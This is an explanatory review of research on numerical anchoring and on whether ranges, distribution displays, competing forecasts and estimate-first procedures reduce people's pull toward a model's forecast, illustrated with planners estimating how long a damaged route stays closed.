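# Ranges, distributions and competing estimates as countermeasures to numerical anchoring

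## What is numerical anchoring, and how is it measured?

Numerical anchoring is people's tendency to give estimates close to a number they have just considered. This number, called the anchor, may be an asking price, a prosecutor's demand, a colleague's guess or the output of a computer model. Psychologists have studied the effect for about half a century, mostly with anchors that carry no information. *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* is a public collection of anchored estimates from 96 studies.

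Anchoring matters wherever software gives a figure to people who must then commit to their own. Suppose a staff, meaning the officers or officials who prepare decisions for a commander or an emergency manager, has to estimate how many hours a damaged route will stay closed, and a forecasting model shows them an estimate of 36. Their estimates will probably move toward 36. Some of that movement is sensible, since the model may draw on repair records that none of them has read. The rest is anchoring bias, which is movement toward an anchor beyond what its informational value justifies. Separating the two is hard, so most of the research begins with anchors that deserve no weight.

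### The two-step experiment

In the standard procedure, participants first say whether an unknown quantity is higher or lower than a given number, and then give their own best estimate of it. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, used this procedure to ask for the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants and used the number it landed on for the comparison. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Participants had watched the wheel spin, so they had no good reason to treat the number as evidence. Payments for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

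Professional experience gives little protection against anchoring. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment with trial judges who averaged more than 15 years on the bench. The judges read the file of a rape case and a sentencing demand from a computer science student who played the prosecutor. Those who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered a demand of 12 months, and law students' sentences shifted by similar amounts. Warnings do not help much either. The chapter also reviews an experiment in which researchers told participants that the anchor would distort their answers, and in which direction, but the effect did not shrink. A line in a training manual warning staff officers about the machine's number is therefore unlikely to be enough.

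Experimenters need anchors that are comparable across questions. In 1995 Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed first collecting estimates from a separate calibration group that sees no anchor. The 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates then serve as the low and high anchors for the other participants. For the route, the calibration group would be planners who have seen no forecast. If 15 percent of them answer below 24 hours and 15 percent above 72, the anchors are 24 and 72 hours. Experimenters can also compare the other participants' estimates with the calibration group's to see how far each anchor moved them.

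### Why estimates stay near the anchor

Researchers still disagree about the cause, and the disagreement has practical consequences, because a remedy that suits one cause can be useless against another.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move in the right direction and stop too soon. In a later version of this explanation, people stop at the first value that seems plausible. A planner who thinks that anything between 40 and 80 hours is possible would stop near 40 if she started from 24, and near 80 if she started from 100. If this is what happens, she needs a different starting point. She could write down her own figure before she sees the machine's, or look at a second forecast on the other side of her plausible range, so that stopping too soon from there errs in the opposite direction. More time and effort should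 also help, but staff in a hurry may not be able to spare them.

Adjustment does not easily explain the effect of plausible anchors. Mussweiler and his co-authors point out that a person who finds 50 hours believable has no reason to adjust away from it. *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) discusses another difficulty, from the calibration method. The low anchor is set so that only 15 percent of the calibration group's estimates fall below it. In the anchored group, a much larger share said in the comparison step that the true value was below the anchor. The anchor had therefore shifted opinion before anyone in that group gave an estimate, when there was nothing yet to adjust.

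The main rival explanation is selective accessibility. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect*, proposed that the comparison step changes which facts come to mind. To decide whether the closure will last more or less than 72 hours, a planner considers whether it could last 72 hours, and so remembers the collapsed culvert and the last repair that overran. When she then makes her estimate, those facts come to mind most easily, and they all suggest a long closure. Had the number been 24, she would have thought of the spare bridging equipment in the depot.

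This account has some direct support. In one experiment that Mussweiler and colleagues describe, participants compared the average price of a German car with either 40,000 or 20,000 marks, then tried to recognise words as quickly as they could. Those given the high figure were faster to recognise names such as Mercedes and BMW, while those given the low figure were faster with the names of cheaper makes. The facts that an anchor brings to mind also have to be relevant to the question. An anchor for the height of the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin shifts estimates of its height more than estimates of its width, although the number is the same.

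If the problem is a one-sided supply of facts, the obvious remedy is to bring out facts on the other side. Chapman and Johnson found that prompting people to consider how the thing they were judging differed from the anchor reduced anchoring. Prompting them for similarities changed nothing, presumably because they were already thinking of similarities. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) drew the same remedy from selective accessibility. A second forecast might also work if it makes people think about why the closure could be shorter or longer. But Chapman and Johnson also found stronger anchoring when participants had first elaborated on the features of the thing to be judged, which gives people more material from which to select facts that fit the anchor. Staff who discuss the route at length without writing down a figure could therefore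 be more influenced by the machine's number.

The scale distortion account holds that an anchor changes how people use the numbers on a scale. On this view, the planner's impression of the damage doesn't change, but after she has considered 24 hours, 60 hours seems very long, so she gives a lower estimate. The distortion should be brief, and any other number on the same scale should override it, which would favour showing several estimates or the two ends of a range. Listing reasons without new numbers should have no effect.

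Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested the claim about overriding. His 512 participants first compared the sizes of thirteen objects, among them the Eiffel Tower and a football field, with random numbers between 1 and 1,000 metres. They then estimated all thirteen sizes in the same order, so twelve other questions in metres came between each anchor and its estimate. The estimates still rose with their own anchors, by about 234 metres over the full range of anchors, and the anchor from the preceding question had no detectable effect. Bahník notes that scale distortion remains possible if participants settled on a size during the comparison and remembered it, or recalled the old anchor when they made their estimate, but the result makes distortion an unlikely main cause. It also suggests that a screen full of other figures in hours will not remove an anchor's effect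 if those figures are about other routes and tasks, and that a competing number probably has to concern the same closure.

The most recent of the main explanations is extremeness aversion, the reluctance to make adjustments that feel large. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, by Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons, reports seven studies with 5,279 participants. In several of them, people predicted the total points in basketball games after seeing an expert's prediction, and the last digit of their phone number determined how far they could depart from it. In one study, 44 percent of those with a limit of 6 points moved by at least 6, compared with 57 percent of those with a limit of 15. All of them knew the limit was arbitrary. A final study, on baseball, removed the limits. Before estimating the number of hits in a game, participants said whether it would fall within a certain distance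 of the expert's figure. Their estimates then differed from that figure by an average of 2.82 hits if they had considered a distance of 1 hit, and 4.03 if they had considered 9.

That last result suggests that displaying a wide interval around the machine's 36 could make an answer of 55 feel ordinary, while a narrow one could make it feel reckless, whatever the reasons for 55. Competing forecasts that lie far apart should have an effect similar to that of a wide interval. However, Lewis and colleagues measured how far people moved, and the expert figures came from betting markets with a good record, so some of the larger adjustments may well have been worse predictions.

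None of these explanations excludes the others. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, tracked the eyes of 97 participants at Tsinghua University as they estimated prices and quantities. With an anchor on the screen, people answered sooner, moved their eyes more often and spent less time on the relevant material, which the researchers interpreted as a search steered by the anchor. In a second experiment, with 31 participants, anchors further from the truth led to larger adjustments, slower answers and lower confidence, a pattern that fits effortful adjustment. This evidence is suggestive at best, because shorter looking times have other possible causes and larger adjustments from more distant anchors are consistent with almost any theory. Toilet tissue was the one clear exception to anchoring in the first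 experiment. Participants gave it much the same price after a low anchor as after a high one, probably because they knew the price from buying it.

A much simpler explanation is that people may move toward a number because they think whoever supplied it meant it to be informative. Experimenters work hard to rule this out by taking numbers from a spun wheel or from phone digits, but staff reading a forecast have good reason to think it was meant to be informative, and they may be right.

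### Two measures of the pull

The anchoring index describes groups. It is the difference between the median estimates after a high and a low anchor, divided by the difference between the two anchors:

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose one group of planners considers 24 hours and gives a median estimate of 40 hours, while another considers 72 hours and gives a median of 58. The anchoring index is (58 − 40) / (72 − 24) = 18/48 = 0.375. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the median estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. The index is 20/55, or 0.36, for the wheel of fortune result and roughly the same for the judges' sentences. Bahník's slope is equivalent to an index of about 0.23.

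Each planner sees only one of the two anchors, so a commander cannot use the index to identify officers who are easily swayed. Röseler (2024) pooled individual susceptibility scores from many studies in a meta-analysis and found that most tasks had very low reliability. A staff therefore should not expect to solve the problem by picking people who resist anchors. Other measures of the group effect include the skew index, which locates an estimate within the range of values a person finds plausible (Lee and Morewedge, 2021).

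Research on advice uses a different measure, the weight of advice. It is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

An officer first estimates 60 hours, sees the machine's forecast of 36 and settles on 51. She moved 9 of the 24 hours between her first estimate and the forecast, so her weight of advice is 9/24 = 0.375. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the forecast, and 1 would mean she adopted it. The measure requires a recorded first estimate, so it can't be used when people see the forecast together with the problem. It can also give extreme scores when the first estimate and the advice are nearly the same. An officer who starts at 38, sees a forecast of 36 and ends at 34 scores 2, although she moved by only four hours.

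Both results are 0.375 only because of the numbers chosen. One comes from comparing groups that saw different anchors, and the other from following one person through a revision.

### When moving toward the machine is right

If someone gives a weight of 0.375 to a number from a spun wheel, all of that weight is bias, because the number is random and has no bearing on the answer. The right weight for a forecast depends on how accurate it is compared with the reader's own estimate.

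Suppose that the officer's errors and the machine's are both unbiased, meaning that over many closures neither runs systematically high or low, and that they are independent, so that the size of her miss says nothing about the size of the machine's. Let H² be the variance of her errors (the average squared error) and M² the variance of the machine's. If her final estimate puts a weight w on the machine's figure and 1 − w on her own, the variance of its error is

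(1 − w)²H² + w²M²

This is smallest when

w = H² / (H² + M²)

that is, when the weight on the machine equals the human error variance divided by the sum of both variances. If her errors have a standard deviation of 20 hours and the machine's a standard deviation of 10, the best weight is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. Starting from 60 with advice of 36, she should have ended at 40.8. She stopped at 51, so by this standard she moved too little.

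With the best weight, the officer's final errors would have a standard deviation of about 9 hours. With her weight of 0.375 it is about 13, and if she had copied the machine it would have been 10. If the accuracies were reversed, with the machine at 20 hours and the officer at 10, the best weight would fall to 0.2 and the best final estimate would be 55.2, so her estimate of 51 would be an overreaction.

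Real forecasts seldom fully meet the assumptions. If the machine's estimates run 20 hours low on average and nobody has corrected for it, the formula must add the square of that error to the machine's variance, and its best weight drops from 0.8 to 400/900, or 0.44. If the officer and the machine both relied on the same faulty damage report, their errors are no longer independent and the simple formula fails. A staff can estimate either variance only if it has kept a record of past forecasts and their outcomes, and many have not.

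Researchers disagree about when it is reasonable to rely on an anchor. Northcraft and Neale had estate agents value a house after reading a listing price of either $65,900 or $83,900, and those shown the higher price gave higher valuations. Chapman and Johnson think the listing price should be irrelevant to an appraisal, while Mussweiler and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of a clearly informative anchor. If Mussweiler and colleagues are right, some of the listing price's effect reflected sound judgment, but the experiment cannot show how much. The same problem applies to any study of machine advice that reports only how far people moved their estimates toward the advice.

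A countermeasure should therefore be judged by the accuracy of the final estimates as well as by how much it reduces their movement. Hiding the forecast altogether would bring the weight of advice to zero but, with the first set of error sizes above, would leave the officer with errors of 20 hours where 9 were possible. An estimate is also no better if it moves less because its author clings to her first guess. A staff wants to reduce overreliance (following the machine's advice when it is wrong) without losing the benefit of the advice when it is right.

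Four countermeasures aim to reduce anchoring. The first replaces the point estimate, the single best guess, with an interval estimate or a distribution display. An interval estimate gives a lower and an upper bound, ideally with the chance that the true value lies between them, and a distribution display plots how likely the different values are. The second shows competing estimates, which are separate forecasts of the same quantity from two or more models, side by side. The third, an estimate-first procedure, has people record their own judgment before they see the machine's and then lets them revise it. The fourth, a consider-the-opposite prompt, tells people to list reasons why a given number could be wrong.

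## Does a range pull judgment less than a single number?

The forecasting screen could show a closure of 20 to 52 hours instead of 36 hours. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 hours, this range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true figure. So far, experiments give little support to the hope that planners will anchor less when they have no single figure to stay close to. Ranges produce anchoring too, and adding one to a machine's forecast tends to make people follow the forecast slightly more.

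### Ranges as anchors

Most anchoring experiments use a point anchor, such as a price of $1,000 for a computer. *The Interval Anchoring Effect* compares point anchors with interval anchors, such as a price between $800 and $1,200. In four experiments on quite different topics, the researchers found strong anchoring with both kinds and no significant difference between them.

The evidence that ranges anchor judgment is firmer than the evidence that they anchor it as strongly as single figures. A non-significant difference may mean that the two are equally strong anchors, or that the experiments were too imprecise to tell them apart. Suppose planners have an anchoring index of 0.40 with single figures and 0.32 with ranges, and the difference of 0.08 has a standard error of 0.10. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.12 to 0.28, so ranges might make anchoring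 somewhat worse or remove more than two-thirds of it. To claim that the two are equivalent, researchers have to name the smallest reduction that would matter in practice and collect enough data to rule it out.

A range could plausibly act as an anchor because, like a single figure, it can bring to mind the facts that fit it. A planner can also work out the midpoint in a second or two, which gives her the 36 again. A forecast interval has one advantage over an arbitrary price bracket, because its width indicates how far she can trust the model, though people may not use that information.

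Negotiation research suggests that people take in both ends of a range. *Tandem Anchoring* (Ames and Mason, 2015) studied range offers, such as a seller asking for "$7,200 to $7,600" for a car. In five studies, using scripted scenarios and live two-person negotiations, people who received range offers often treated both numbers as clues to the other side's bottom line. A range also made an extreme counteroffer seem less polite. Some range offers won better terms for the person making them without harming the relationship, but the benefits depended on how wide and how extreme the range was.

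The bargaining finding applies only partly to estimation, because a seller chooses her numbers to serve her own interest and the final price is whatever the two sides accept. The route will reopen at a certain hour whatever the staff estimates, and the model's forecast does not hide a lowest acceptable price. Staff also have no reason to worry about being rude to a model, although a junior planner might hesitate to go far outside a range that a senior engineer has just briefed. The part of the finding most likely to carry over is that both ends of a range supply information.

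If both ends of a range affect estimates, their order might too. Bahník, Houdek and colleagues (2019), in *Variations on anchoring*, gave people two anchors that pulled in opposite directions and found signs that the second influenced the estimate. People usually write the higher bound second, so "20 to 52 hours" could lead to longer estimates than "52 down to 20". This is speculation, since two separate anchors differ from two ends of one interval, but a staff could easily test it.

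### Does a wide range leave more room for an anchor?

Another worry is that a wide interval makes people easier to sway. It is based on Lee and Morewedge's *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects*, which reports 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults. Noise here is the width of the range of values that a person finds plausible. Lee and Morewedge increased it by having participants judge larger quantities, which people estimate less precisely. Most people can judge a group of ten dots to within one or two, but may be wrong by hundreds about a group of a thousand. The experiments covered the most that participants would pay for hotels and doughnuts, and the number of dots in a display. Anchoring effects grew with the size of what participants judged.

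Lee and Morewedge also compared relevant with irrelevant anchors and found that noise amplified an existing anchoring bias but did not produce one by itself. Suppose a low anchor draws planners to a point 30 percent of the way up their plausible range, and a high anchor draws them to a point 70 percent of the way up. The two groups' estimates will differ by 8 hours if the range is 20 hours wide and by 24 hours if it is 60 hours wide, although the bias is the same. A staff should therefore expect anchors to shift estimates by more hours when a closure is likely to last weeks than when it is likely to last a day.

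Displaying a wide interval may not have the same result, because the noise in these experiments was in people's own judgments and nobody varied a displayed interval. An engineer who thought the closure would last 30 to 45 hours might become less sure after seeing the model's range of 20 to 52, which would leave more room for an anchor. A newly arrived officer who would have believed anything from 10 to 120 hours might become more sure after seeing the same range, which would leave less room. The effect could therefore run either way, depending on what people knew beforehand. Researchers could test this by asking people for their lowest and highest plausible values before and after they see the interval.

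### When one end becomes the anchor

Displays sometimes show only one end of a range, usually the worse one, as in a warning that a route "may stay closed for up to 52 hours". *The effect of uncertainty visualizations on decision making in weather forecasting* (Nadav-Greenberg, Joslyn and Taing, 2008) found that showing people a maximum led them to forecast higher wind speeds.

This fits the explanations of anchoring, since readers who see only a maximum have no other number to start from. But the maximum is a poor guide to the most likely value. In a 90 percent interval with equal chances of a miss on either side, the closure will exceed the upper bound only one time in twenty. Showing the lower bound as well gives readers a low value to consider and makes clear that 52 hours is the edge of the forecast.

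People shown a complete display may not give all of it equal attention. *Anchoring Bias and Ensembles* (2024), a blog post by a regular user of weather models, describes looking at an ensemble (a set of forecasts for the same event) with 82 members, covering snowfall in Utah. The writer couldn't help looking first at the snowiest forecast, which predicted about 28.5 inches, and then looked straight at the maximum on the next chart too. This is one person's account, and that person was plainly hoping for snow. An officer who dreads a long closure might well look first at the top of the range too.

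An early worst-case forecast can also keep influencing judgment after it has been revised. In *Weather warning uncertainty*, participants watched a series of warnings about an approaching hurricane and then judged the threat. Those who had seen a category 5 warning, the most severe, generally overestimated the threat wherever in the series it came, even when the storm had weakened in later updates. A second experiment, which tested whether contrast between the warnings was responsible, found a similar pattern. The size of the effect depended on the kind of judgment, so it may differ between an estimate in hours and a general sense of danger. Still, a planner told 52 hours in the morning may not fully accept a revised forecast of 30 in the afternoon.

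Sarma and Hedayati (2025) ran three experiments on decisions that people made after seeing several forecasts. When the forecasts were evenly spread, participants gave more weight to the worst case than to the best. When most of the forecasts were close to one end, participants sometimes discounted the one that looked like an outlier. Giving the worst case extra weight is reasonable if running out of fuel is worse than carrying too much, but it causes trouble when it changes the estimate itself. Suppose the best estimate is 36 hours, a planner raises it to 44 because she has seen the worst case of 52, and the supply officer then adds his usual safety margin of 12 hours. The convoy now carries supplies for 56 hours, and the staff has allowed for the worst case twice. Recording the estimate and the margin separately would prevent this.

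### How people judge a range afterwards

How people judge past forecasts affects how much they rely on the next one. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) found in *The boundary effect* that people judge a range largely by whether the outcome fell inside it, and pay little attention to how far the outcome was from the most likely value.

In their first experiment, 250 Americans read about two geologists who had predicted how far lava would flow from a volcano. One gave a range of 25 to 35 km and the other a range of 5 to 55 km. Some participants also read that both geologists thought 30 km most likely, but this made no difference. Before learning the outcome, 88 percent considered the geologist with the narrow range more certain, and 87 percent thought he was using more advanced models. Participants then learned that the lava had flowed 45, 55 or 65 km. They judged the wide forecast about as correct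 at 55 km, the edge of its range, as at 45 km, and much less correct at 65 km. They considered the narrow forecast clearly wrong in every case, although it had the same midpoint.

The problem remained even when the probabilities were stated. In another experiment, one geologist predicted with 50 percent probability that floodwater would reach 4 to 7 km, while another predicted with 90 percent probability that it would reach 2 to 9 km. Both statements could describe the same forecast. When the flood ended up outside the narrow range but within the wide one, participants rated the wide prediction 6.06 out of 7 for correctness on average and the narrow one 3.17, even though a 50 percent interval should miss half the time.

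Teigen and colleagues told 180 students that one hydrologist expected a lake to rise by 40 cm and another expected 20 to 60 cm. Ratings of the single figure fell steadily as the actual rise went from 40 to 70 cm, but ratings of the range hardly changed until the rise exceeded 60 cm. Ratings of the hydrologists' expertise and trustworthiness followed the same pattern.

The staff will therefore probably judge a forecast of 20 to 52 hours equally good whether the closure lasts 37 hours or 51, although in the second case the model's best guess is 15 hours too low. A model could also earn a good reputation just by giving very wide ranges. To prevent this, the staff could record both whether each outcome fell within the range and how far it was from the best guess.

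The wording of a bound matters too. In a final experiment, 195 students saw a range of 20 to 60 cm and chose a figure for how far the lake "can" rise. Most chose 60, and those who did still considered the statement reasonably accurate when the water rose by 70 cm. Telling planners that a closure "can last 52 hours" may therefore leave them more open to a longer one than calling 52 hours the maximum, although both phrases give them the same high number to start from.

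### Rounding the figure instead

A wide range can be so vague that people prefer a wrong answer. Teigen and colleagues describe an experiment by Yaniv and Foster in which participants learned that Chicago and New York are 713 miles apart by air. Ninety percent of them preferred an estimate of 730 to 780 miles to one of 700 to 1,500 miles, although only the wider range includes the true distance. Commanders may feel the same about a forecast of 20 to 52 hours, and a staff might be tempted to report "about 40 hours" instead.

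Rounding reduces accuracy only slightly. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 hours, rounding its forecasts to the nearest ten hours raises this to about 10.4. A rounded figure may also seem less authoritative than an exact one. Most participants in the lava experiment took a narrow range as a sign of better models, but that experiment compared ranges, so applying its result to rounded numbers is a guess.

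Rounding conveys the wrong amount of uncertainty. A reader could easily take "about 40" to mean 35 to 45. With a best guess of 36 and a standard deviation of 10, the chance that the closure will end within that band is only about 36 percent. Rounding also still gives the staff a single number, and 40 can anchor them as 36 did. It is a reasonable way to avoid false precision, but it can't replace an interval when planners need to know how wrong the forecast might be.

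### Adding a range to a machine's forecast

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, tested whether people follow a model less when its estimate includes a statement of uncertainty, which none of the experiments discussed so far measured. They ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants. In most of them, participants predicted the results of sports matches and then saw a statistical model's best guess, either alone or with an interval around it. Payment depended on accuracy. For one American football game, the best guess might be 45 points in total, with a 75 percent chance of a total between 30 and 60.

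In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with an interval, and the difference was significant in seven. When participants had to choose between their own prediction and the advice, the interval typically raised the share choosing the advice by about 3 percentage points. In two studies, participants could revise their predictions freely, so Gaertig and Simmons could calculate the weight of advice. In the football study, it was 0.30 without an interval and 0.32 with one, not a significant difference. In a study of COVID-19 deaths, it rose significantly, from 0.48 to 0.52.

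In the COVID-19 study, conducted in July 2020, participants predicted how many COVID-19 deaths the United States would have recorded by 1 August, then saw a forecast from one of 16 real models. One forecast had a best guess of 146,000 and a 95 percent interval of 140,000 to 158,000. The interval had opposite effects on different people, so averages hide much of what happened.

| Study | First estimate | Weight of advice, best guess only | Weight of advice, with interval |
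|---|---|---|---|
| Football | Inside the interval | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Football | Outside the interval | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| COVID-19 deaths | Inside the interval | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| COVID-19 deaths | Outside the interval | 0.49 | 0.56 |

In the COVID-19 study, people whose first estimate was within the model's interval moved less when they saw the interval, presumably because they could see that their own figure was reasonable. Those outside it moved more. About three-quarters of participants were outside, so the average weight on the advice rose. Both differences were significant, while neither of the football differences was. Gaertig and Simmons's analysis was exploratory, and in the other studies the interval seldom reduced advice-following among people inside it, but it more consistently increased advice-following among people outside it.

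An officer who first estimated 60 hours falls outside the model's interval of 20 to 52 hours. If she behaved like the COVID-19 participants, she would revise to about 48 hours after seeing only the model's estimate of 36, and to about 47 after seeing the interval as well. A colleague who began with 45 hours would move to about 41 without the interval and just under 42 with it. The interval makes little difference to a staff that must plan in whole days, but it can increase the estimate's pull on someone whose first judgment lies outside it and reduce the pull on someone whose judgment lies inside.

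The width of the interval seemed to matter little. In the last study, participants predicted other people's preferences, such as how many of 100 people liked politics more than sport. They chose a human adviser's figure over their own 34.8 percent of the time when it came without an interval, 40.6 percent with a 75 percent interval and 40.8 percent with a wider 95 percent interval. This doesn't settle whether a wide interval makes large adjustments feel less extreme, as the experiments by Lewis and colleagues would suggest, because participants could only choose one of the two figures and couldn't adjust by a larger or smaller amount.

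A likely reason for the increase is that an interval makes the adviser seem more competent. Participants in that last study rated the advice as more accurate when it had an interval, although the best guess was the same. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people who tend to think reflectively regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect of reflective thinking disappeared when the situation was highly certain. Staff officers trained to question forecasts might therefore find an honest interval especially persuasive.

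Gaertig and Simmons always left the best guess on the screen, so their results concern adding a range to a single figure. A display that showed only 20 to 52 hours might work differently. A fan chart can also present a single figure if it has a line through the median. Participants had made their own predictions first, which may have reduced the pull of the figures they saw.

### Does the range make estimates more accurate?

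In both studies that measured the weight of advice, the models' best guesses were closer to the truth on average than the participants' first estimates. Giving those guesses more weight should therefore have made most people's answers more accurate, although Gaertig and Simmons set out to measure how far people followed advice, not how accurate their final answers were.

An interval can increase reliance on poor advice as well as good advice. In one baseball study, the adviser's predictions were random numbers between 13 and 26 hits, and participants' own predictions were better. Adding an interval still raised the share of choices that went to the adviser from 31.1 to 35.4 percent, which probably made the submitted predictions worse. In another study, which compared good with random advice, participants followed the good advice more often, but Gaertig and Simmons found no sign that the interval's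 effect depended on the quality of the advice. Showing people the adviser's past performance did not detectably change the interval's effect either.

The likely effect on accuracy is small in either case. In the earlier example, the officer's errors have a standard deviation of 20 hours and the model's have a standard deviation of 10. If an interval raises her weight of advice from 0.48 to 0.52, the standard deviation of her final errors falls from about 11.5 hours to 10.9. If the two standard deviations are swapped, so that she is more accurate than the model, it rises from about 10.9 hours to 11.5.

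Effects this small are hard to detect, which is one reason to be cautious about new experiments with AI systems. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports how 69 participants used numerical forecasts from AI systems and a human expert. When the only advice came from an "enterprise AI", the fitted weight on it was 0.65, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.79. A change of 0.04 would be too small to detect in a sample of that size. On the usual weight-of-advice measure, participants gave 0.41 to a "personal AI" and 0.44 to the human expert, similar to what Gaertig and Simmons found with older statistical models.

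The evidence that displayed uncertainty improves accuracy is better when the answer is a category. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) studied AI systems that list several possible labels, chosen so that the list contains the correct one with a stated frequency, and concluded that people could use these lists effectively. But a planner given a range of 20 to 52 hours can't check each number the way someone identifying an animal in a photograph can check each label against the picture. She can also easily find the midpoint of the range, whereas a list of labels has none.

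## Does it matter how a distribution is drawn?

All of Gaertig and Simmons's displays included the best guess. A distribution display can mark it with a line or leave readers to find it, and can show the chances as areas, bands, lines or dots. These choices usually make only a small difference. The type of chart mainly affects how accurately people read the chances, while a line through the middle affects where they look and which figure they give.

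### Reading a chance from each display

Suppose the staff will send a convoy on a long detour if the closure is likely enough to exceed 45 hours. The model's best estimate is still 36 hours, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 10 hours, so the chance of exceeding 45 is about 18 percent. Fan charts and spaghetti plots show a quantity over time, so for those the model would forecast how many metres of road remain blocked at each hour.

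| Display | What it contains | How to find the chance of more than 45 hours | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density plot | A curve that is higher over more likely values | Judge how much of the area lies to the right of 45 | About 18 percent, with perfect judgment |
| Cumulative plot | A curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent | Read its height at 45 (82 percent) and subtract from 100 | 18 percent |
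| Fan chart | Shaded bands, here for the middle 50 and 90 percent of outcomes | See which bands still include blocked road at 45 hours | Between 5 and 25 percent |
| Spaghetti plot | One line for each run of the model, here ten | Count the runs with road still blocked at 45 hours | 2 in 10 |
| Box plot | A box around the middle 50 percent, with whiskers to the 10th and 90th percentiles | See that 45 lies between the box and the end of the whisker | Between 10 and 25 percent |
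| Quantile dot plot | 20 dots, each standing for a 5 percent chance | Count the dots to the right of 45 | 4 in 20 |
| Animated outcomes | One possible closure at a time | Count the frames that exceed 45 | About 4 in 20 |

Fan charts and box plots give only a rough answer because they mark a few percentiles, and 45 hours falls between two of them. Plain interval bars have the same weakness, so *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) added exact probabilities to them. Density plots show the whole distribution, but readers have to compare areas, which people often get wrong. The post *Subtleties of discretized density plots* explains that dots replace this task with a simpler one. Dots are less useful for rare events. If each of the 20 dots sits in the middle of its 5 percent of the distribution, the last one is at about 56 hours, although the closure has a 1 percent chance of lasting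 more than 59.

Animated outcomes, also called hypothetical outcome plots, take time to watch. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) showed 2.5 frames per second, so a loop of 20 outcomes, chosen to represent the distribution evenly, lasted eight seconds. If the frames are random draws instead, an estimate of an 18 percent chance has a standard error of about 9 percentage points after 20 frames. Reducing that to 4 points takes 100 frames, or 40 seconds.

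### Which displays do people read best?

Kay, Kola and colleagues devised the quantile dot plot in *When (ish) is My Bus?* (2016) so that riders checking bus arrival times on their phones could count chances at a glance. In their experiment, the variance of people's probability estimates was about 1.15 times lower with a small number of dots than with density plots, which made the estimates 1 to 3 percentage points more precise. The gain was modest, and participants found the density plots better looking.

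People also made better decisions with dots in an experiment by Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. Participants decided when to catch a bus. Each decision led to a simulated arrival, and participants could earn more by, for example, waiting less at the stop. With plots of 50 dots, their expected payoffs were 97 percent of the best possible, 5 percentage points more than with no information about uncertainty (95 percent confidence interval: 2 to 8). Each person's decisions were also more consistent. Cumulative plots did nearly as well, although earlier researchers had considered them too difficult for the public. Both did better than written statements of probability, whose usefulness depended on which probability they gave.

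In the bus experiment, decisions with the best displays improved by about 5 percentage points over the session, as participants saw the outcome of each choice. A staff that forecasts one closure every few weeks gets much less feedback, and might at first get little or no advantage from these displays. New readers may also need an explanation of the display. In a pilot study for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), participants who didn't know quantile dot plots thought they looked fuzzier than density plots. After the researchers added an explanation in a second pilot, participants ranked the dot plots as more concrete than the density plots.

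*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) points out that the display without uncertainty in the bus experiment gave the mean arrival time, and that a perfectly rational reader who knew how the experiment generated its forecasts could have worked out the whole distribution from that mean. The dots therefore helped people by making the chances easier to use.

The widest recent comparison of formats comes from central banking. In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues showed invented inflation forecasts to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, including economics PhD students, financial journalists and central bank staff. They compared a point forecast with a fan chart, a range, a box plot, a dot plot and a "speedometer" (a dial with coloured sectors for different outcomes). Each participant saw five forecasts and could earn a bonus for correct answers.

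About 80 percent of the public and over 95 percent of the experts identified the central forecast, with no significant differences between formats. The formats differed much more when participants had to say how likely inflation was to fall between two given values. An estimated 50 percent of the public answered correctly with a fan chart, 42 percent with a box plot or a speedometer, and 17 percent with a range. Experts reached 80 percent with the fan chart but only 29 percent with the box plot. The public rated the point forecast easiest to understand, at 4.9 on a seven-point scale, followed by the fan chart at 4.1. Both groups rated the speedometer lowest.

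Half of the public thought the point forecast showed little uncertainty, although it contained no information about uncertainty. The other half correctly answered that they couldn't tell.

Dot plots caused a similar misunderstanding. Unlike in a quantile dot plot, each of the nine dots in this experiment was one forecaster's best guess, as in the charts the US Federal Reserve publishes, so their spread reflected disagreement among forecasters. Many participants took the dots as a sign of low uncertainty, and more than three-quarters of the public gave a specific probability that neither the dot plot nor the point forecast could support. Nearly all the experts recognised that they lacked the information to give one. On the route, nine engineers who have read the same damage report might all guess between 34 and 38 hours, even though the closure could easily last 25 or 50. A planner who mistook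 their nine dots for a quantile dot plot would think a closure of more than 45 hours almost impossible. Any display with dots therefore needs a label explaining what one dot means.

### Adding a line through the middle

In *Understanding representations of uncertainty, an eye-tracking study*, Mulder, Williams and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of a median line directly. The 65 participants, all students at the University of Reading, received a fixed payment. The researchers chose forecasts of ice thickness because few people have opinions about it. Participants saw seven displays: a single line, plus a spaghetti plot, a fan chart and a box plot, each of these three with and without a median line. Each display appeared with a 30, 50 and 70 percent chance that the ice would be more than 1 metre thick, making 21 forecasts.

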